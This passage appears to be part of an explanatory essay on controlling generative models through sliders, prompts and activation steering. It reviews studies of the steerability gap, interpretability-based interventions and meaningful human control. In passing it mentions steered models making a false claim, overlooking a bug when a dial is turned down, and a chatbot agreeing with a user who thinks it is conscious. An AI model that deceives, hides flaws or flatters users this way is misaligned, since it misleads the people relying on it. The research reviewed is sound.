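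In the main experiment, three small language models had to write a story at a requested level of formality, with feedback on its formality score after each attempt. Without examples in the prompt, none covered the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. When the target was 25.65% formal, Qwen's first line scored 12.27% and its second, "i'm really fed up with the rain today", scored 25.24%. When the target was 96.31%, Qwen kept rewording "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", but the score stayed near 99.6%.

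Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, but even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average when it had no examples, compared with 33 for random scores. Success on one task didn't predict success on another. Gemma was good at formality but could not reliably produce both even and odd numbers from the different starting texts.

Two image models had a different problem with colour saturation. According to the appendix, they produced every level of saturation, but the correlation between the level requested and the level produced was below 0.1. The main text calls saturation uncontrollable, which better describes what a user would experience. With a slider on such a model, the user could hardly predict a picture's saturation from the slider's position.

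These experiments all used prompts, but the method also applies to steering. Testing a single slider would be easier because a designer could try every position instead of sampling. This test would have revealed the steering direction that could never make a model prefer "below" to "above". The result would still hold only for the starting texts and scoring program the designer chose.

### Outputs that people can't find

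Sometimes a model can produce exactly what a person wants, but the person can't get it to. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate this problem from the limits of the model itself:

shortfall = (best possible − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user gets)

They call the first part the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap. If the ideal picture would be worth 10 to an illustrator, the model's best picture is worth 9, and the illustrator ends up with one worth 5, then the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. A better model could recover at most one of the five lost points, whereas a better interface could recover four.

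To measure the steerability gap, the researchers had a model generate a picture and asked people to reproduce it with the same model. This guarantees that the model can produce the target, as in Ross and colleagues' test of image sliders. 277 people worked on 554 pictures from ten image models, with five prompts for each picture. Other people judged 60% of the results unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%.

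Practice hardly helped, and much of what looked like learning was probably luck. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A language model also rewrote each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any of the results. The best of these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the human improvement when the model had the same number of attempts as the person, and 87% when it had 20.

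The users' descriptions weren't always the problem. In 54% of cases, judges thought a person's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model made from it. A smaller study with language models had similar results. People tried to get a model to turn a news headline into a target headline without using the target's words, and judges were very satisfied with 17% of the results. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may follow descriptions more closely.

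Vafa and colleagues then changed the interface but kept the model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. After an initial prompt, users saw two variations of their picture and chose one or kept what they had. The software made the variations by changing the numbers from which the model generates the picture. A more advanced version had learned from simulated users how much to change the numbers at each stage. The table shows how often, in a study with 500 people, the last picture was closer to the target than the first.

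| Method | Varied pictures | Geometric tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| Choosing variations | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Choosing variations, learned step sizes | 74.2% | 70.7% |

The learned version may have had a small advantage, because its training used the same similarity score that the researchers used to judge the results. Still, choosing variations beat rewriting even without that advantage. Since the model was the same throughout, this is good evidence that the interface affects how much control people have.

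A model that can draw only one picture is perfectly steerable, because users always get the best it can do. In one experiment, limiting a model to fewer random starting points made it easier to steer but narrowed the range of pictures it produced. A writing tool with three sliders could likewise seem easy to control because it limits what people can produce, so a fair test has to measure both which results the tool rules out and how easily people can get the ones it allows.

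### Does the change match the label?

A dial labelled "yoga" should make a model mention yoga and still answer the question. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) judged four interpretability methods by whether they could do this. The methods, which all turn activations into readable features, were sparse autoencoders, linear probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies a model's final step to an earlier layer to see which words that layer's activations would make most likely, and the tuned lens adds a learned correction.

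For each method, the software raised the value of one feature and converted the result back into activations. The researchers did this for ten topics, including coffee, chess and yoga, with 210 open-ended prompts and four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. An intervention counted as successful if the topic word appeared in the output. A language model also graded whether the text was grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt, and its grades agreed fairly well with human ones.

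The methods measure strength in different units, so the researchers compared them by the relative size of the change:

‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

Here x is the list of activations before the change and x′ is the list after it. For example, moving from (3, 4) to (3.6, 4.8) changes a vector of length 5 by a vector of length 1, so the relative size of the change is 0.2.

Stronger interventions succeeded more often, up to a point, but made the text less coherent. When the text stayed nearly as coherent as normal, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. Sparse autoencoders, probes and ordinary steering vectors mostly did worse. The probes weren't good controls even though they had identified every topic with 100% accuracy on test examples. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods, as it did in AxBench.

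Some of the successes were not very useful. One steered model wrote, "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree," which counts as a success because it contains the right word. Counting words also favours the two lens methods, whose features are single words. The logit lens could not steer a model towards writing in French, since no single word stands for a language.

An intervention can also damage more than coherence. TalkTuner's false claim about flights to Hawaii, for example, was coherent. The directions from sparse autoencoders were nearly at right angles to those from the logit lens, even when both produced the right topic, so different methods may have different side effects. Two tools could therefore have controls with the same name that change the model in quite different ways.

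*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes a broader set of tests. Besides reach, it covers whether a negative setting has the opposite effect, how the behaviour changes with strength, and whether feedback can guide the setting to a chosen target. It also covers whether other behaviour stays the same and whether the intervention works on new inputs. A trial hits its target if

|m* − M| ≤ τ

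where m* is the desired measurement, M is the final one and τ is the permitted error. The test of negative settings would be useful for Anthropic's "code errors" dial, which made the model overlook a bug when researchers turned it down.

These tests could also show whether a clearer display is worth having. *ObserverBench* (2026) examines whether a simpler reading of a model's internal state leads to a better choice of intervention. If it doesn't, people may understand the display more easily without controlling the model any better.

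### Who answers for the result?

Using an accurate slider can still cause harm that nobody takes responsibility for. The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where it may be unclear who is to blame if a machine selects the wrong target. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that the term still has no agreed definition.

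Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, start from two conditions proposed by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. Under the tracking condition, a system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons, much as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not to humidity. Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system has to understand both how it works and what is morally at stake. From these conditions they derive four properties:

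1. The system has explicit boundaries, moral as well as technical, and the AI stays within them.
2. The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's abilities.
3. The people responsible have the ability and the authority to control the system.
4. Every action of the AI is linked to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Suppose a company builds an assistant that summarises job applications and gives recruiters a slider from −5 to 5 for Anthropic's "Gender bias awareness" feature. A recruiter who wants to be fair turns it all the way up. In Anthropic's tests, turning this feature up increased both gender bias and age bias. The effect on real summaries could be different, but the recruiter has no way of knowing what it is.

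The range of −5 to 5 protects the model's abilities. The company would still have to decide which uses are ethical, such as whether recruiters may use different settings for different applicants, and make the software enforce those decisions.

The slider fails the requirement for compatible representations because the recruiter expects less bias from a setting that may produce more. Relabeling it "Discussion of gender" would avoid falsely implying that it reduces bias, but the recruiter would still need to know about its effect on age bias.

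Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues judge ability and authority by a rule from research on human-machine systems: people should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. The recruiter has the authority to move the slider but sees one summary at a time, and a small bias shows up only across hundreds of applications. Holding the recruiter solely responsible for that bias would be unfair. The company can run tests on that scale, so it should carry more of the responsibility.

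The link between actions and decisions is the easiest requirement to meet. The software could record who moved the slider, when and why, so that someone investigating a complaint could find the setting used for a summary. It would also have to remind recruiters, as they move the slider, that the change may affect people's chances of getting a job. GAM Changer's edit history and confirmation step could serve as examples.

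Most of these repairs involve testing, rules and records rather than a better steering vector. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the four properties necessary but not sufficient, and each is a matter of degree. A company could have all four to a high degree and still discriminate on purpose.

### Feeling in control

People value having some control even when it is very limited. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied people's reluctance to use algorithms they know are imperfect. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted 20 students' percentiles on a maths test and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

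One group had to choose between the model's unchanged predictions and their own. A second group could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles if they chose to use the model. A third group could overrule 10 of the model's 20 predictions, and a fourth saw the model's predictions and could use them however they liked.

In three experiments, people were considerably more willing to use the model if they could change its predictions, and they made better predictions as a result. The size of the changes they were allowed to make had little effect on whether they chose to use the model. In the third experiment, people who could change the predictions were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model predicted better than they did.

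This can happen even when people's corrections don't help. Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which human adjustments often made algorithmic forecasts worse. They argue that a little control persuades people to rely on a model that predicts better than they do, and that limiting the adjustments keeps people from doing much damage. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also lists a desire for agency among the causes of people's reluctance to use algorithms.

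The experiments show that people are more willing to use a model when they have control over it. This could help a hospital whose doctors ignore an accurate risk model, but a company could use the same method to get people to accept a poor one. The experiments don't show that people can make the model do what they want.

In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had control settings, whether the settings worked or behaved randomly. When the feed didn't match their expectations, people often blamed themselves, even if the settings were random.

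People can easily overestimate their control over a news feed, because they don't know which posts they would have seen otherwise. Users of a style slider have the same problem if they see only the new version of a text. Even with a side-by-side comparison, they may credit the slider with a random change.

User studies could check whether ratings reflect real control by including a sham slider, which pushes the model's activations as far as the real one does but in a random direction. If people rate both sliders equally highly, their ratings show that they like having a slider, not that the real one works. Designers can still use ratings to learn whether people enjoy a tool, but they should also test whether users can reach a given target with it.

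### Should people control what they don't understand?

*You should not control what you do not understand* (Barbosa and Barbosa, 2020) argues that companies may be tempted to give users control over AI models just to keep them happy. Users who don't understand a model have to experiment, and experimenting leads to mistakes. These mistakes don't matter much in a drawing program, but they can do serious harm when a model's output affects somebody's health or job.

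People normally learn software by trying things and undoing them. Barbosa and Barbosa think this works less well with AI, whose behaviour may be too complex or unpredictable to learn by trial and error. Users also don't know what data a model learned from, so they can't tell which new situations it will handle badly. The researchers conclude that explanation should come before control.

People often come to understand a system by controlling it, especially if its changes are visible and reversible, as Shneiderman recommended. Ross and colleagues' picture-matching experiments support this, but mainly for sliders that each control a single property.

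The picture-choosing experiment suggests that users can also need only a fairly shallow understanding. Those who picked variations knew nothing about the numbers the software was changing, yet they got closer to their targets than users who wrote prompts. They only needed to recognise a better picture. People need to understand the effect of their choice, which they can sometimes see without knowing how the model works.

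An interface gives real control only if it shows the effects that matter. A person choosing a picture sees the whole result, and a physician redrawing a risk curve sees every value on it. A recruiter using a slider sees one summary but not the bias across other applications. More practice wouldn't help, because the screen never shows that bias.

Returning the slider to 0 doesn't help an applicant who has already received a rejection. For decisions about other people, a sensible compromise is to let users practise on old or invented cases, and see the results for the whole group, before their settings affect anyone. A writer adjusting the tone of a draft doesn't need this practice.

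### Who has access, and whose wishes prevail?

Steering and editing both require access to a model's internals. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware has that access. Vafa and colleagues used an open model for the picture-choosing experiment because they could not make the necessary changes through companies' online services. They ran it on a server with eight H100 processors. A university laboratory can get access to such a server, but most people who use image generators cannot, so even an open model gives them only the controls that someone has built for it.

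With a closed model, the company decides which controls exist and for how long, as Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude. Outsiders can still measure what a closed model does. Cheng and colleagues' method needs only inputs and outputs, so an auditor could use it to show that a chatbot fails to reach some level of formality. But the auditor couldn't use it to find out why the chatbot fails, and couldn't repair the chatbot.

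A company could also offer sliders without publishing the weights. The user would send a slider position with the prompt, and the company's server would steer the model. The company could then limit the slider's range and record the settings. However, users would have to trust that the slider affects the model, which Vaccaro's findings suggest they are bad at judging for themselves. The company could also change or remove the slider at any time, as Goodfire did with its feature service. Wider access lets more people study and correct models, but it can also be used to weaken their safeguards.

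When people disagree about how a model should behave, whoever runs it usually gets their way, which for a closed model means the provider. An individual may run an open model, but often another company does, and its customers have no more say than they would with a closed model. People who never use the model can influence it only indirectly, mainly through the law.

Giving the operator more control doesn't settle such disagreements. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that a system can be under the meaningful control of some people and still produce results that society finds unacceptable. Liu and Xu argue that society, not programmers, should agree on the ethical priorities of self-driving cars. They would also let AI handle low-risk tasks alone and leave the final decision in high-risk ones to humans, but this leaves open which people should decide.

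One reasonable approach is to look at who bears the consequences. The formality of a private letter mostly concerns its writer, so the writer should decide it. The recruiter's slider mostly affects applicants, who can't adjust it and may not know it exists. Neither the recruiter nor the company should make the final decision about that slider, and discrimination law is a better source of limits than their preferences.

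The hardest cases are those in which users may harm themselves. Someone who believes he has awakened a conscious chatbot may want it to keep agreeing with him, while the provider wants to cap its persona. He would suffer most of the harm, which is a reason to respect his wishes, but he may be unable to judge the risk. The provider isn't neutral, because it may profit from long conversations or fear a lawsuit. If it overrides him, it should publish the rule it applies so that he or a regulator can challenge it.
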